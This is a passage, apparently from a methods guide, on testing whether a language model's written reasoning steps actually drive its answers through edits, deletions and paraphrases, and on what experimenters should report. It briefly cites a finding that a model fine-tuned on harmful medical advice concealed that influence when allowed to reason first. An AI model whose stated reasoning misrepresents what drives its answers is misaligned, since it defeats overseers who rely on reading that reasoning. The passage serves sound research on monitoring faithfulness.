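| Change when the question changes, but not when any single step does | Something in the question influences the answer. | That the influence bypassed the reasoning. It may be spread over many sentences. |

If a paraphrase changes the answer as often as a reversal does, the test supports none of these verdicts. Yang and colleagues point out that such a result means only that the experiment could not distinguish the two effects, so the step's content may still matter.

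### What to report

Readers can judge a verdict only if they know how the experimenter reached it. A report should include:

- the rule for dividing the text into steps, and whether the experimenter fixed it beforehand
- the exact wording of each step and each edit
- whether the model rewrote the later text or the experimenter kept it
- whether the model continued the edited text as its own reasoning or read it as a quotation
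- the number of runs of each version, and of all the steps and questions tested, including those that showed no effect
- the number of unreadable answers in each version, and how the experimenter counted them
- the result of every control, with intervals
- the model's version, provider, dates of use and settings
- the instructions given to any language model that judged the results

The result can depend heavily on how the model receives the edited text. Bhowal and colleagues gave LLaVA-Med the same edits in two ways. It adopted the implied answer in 33.3% of eligible cases when the prompt presented the text as evidence, and in 73.5% when the model had to continue the text as its own reasoning. For MedGemma, the figures were 55.9% and 61.6%.

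Unreadable answers could explain the drop after deletion in the shop case. Suppose that, of the 10 runs that did not answer "No" after the deletion, 4 answered "Yes" and 6 were blank, while the original text produced 4 "Yes" answers and no blanks. The rate of "No" would then have fallen by 6 points, even though the model chose "Yes" no more often than before.

The settings matter even when they seem routine. According to the network's guidance, answers can vary at temperature 0, and different providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. Kaplan found that a model fine-tuned on mostly harmful medical advice answered much like one trained on correct advice, as long as it could reason first. With reasoning turned off, the harmful training clearly affected its answers.

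If a language model decides whether deleted content has returned, its mistakes affect the result. Young found overall rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6% when three methods judged the same reasoning, and recommends publishing the full instructions and a range of results. High agreement with human judges doesn't rule out false findings. In Arawjo's simulations with ratings on a five-point scale, several measures of agreement were in the range researchers call "almost perfect" when the risk of a false finding was highest. Arawjo recommends having people label a random sample and using those labels to correct the statistics. The network also advises keeping the complete inputs and outputs so others can recount the answers under a different rule.
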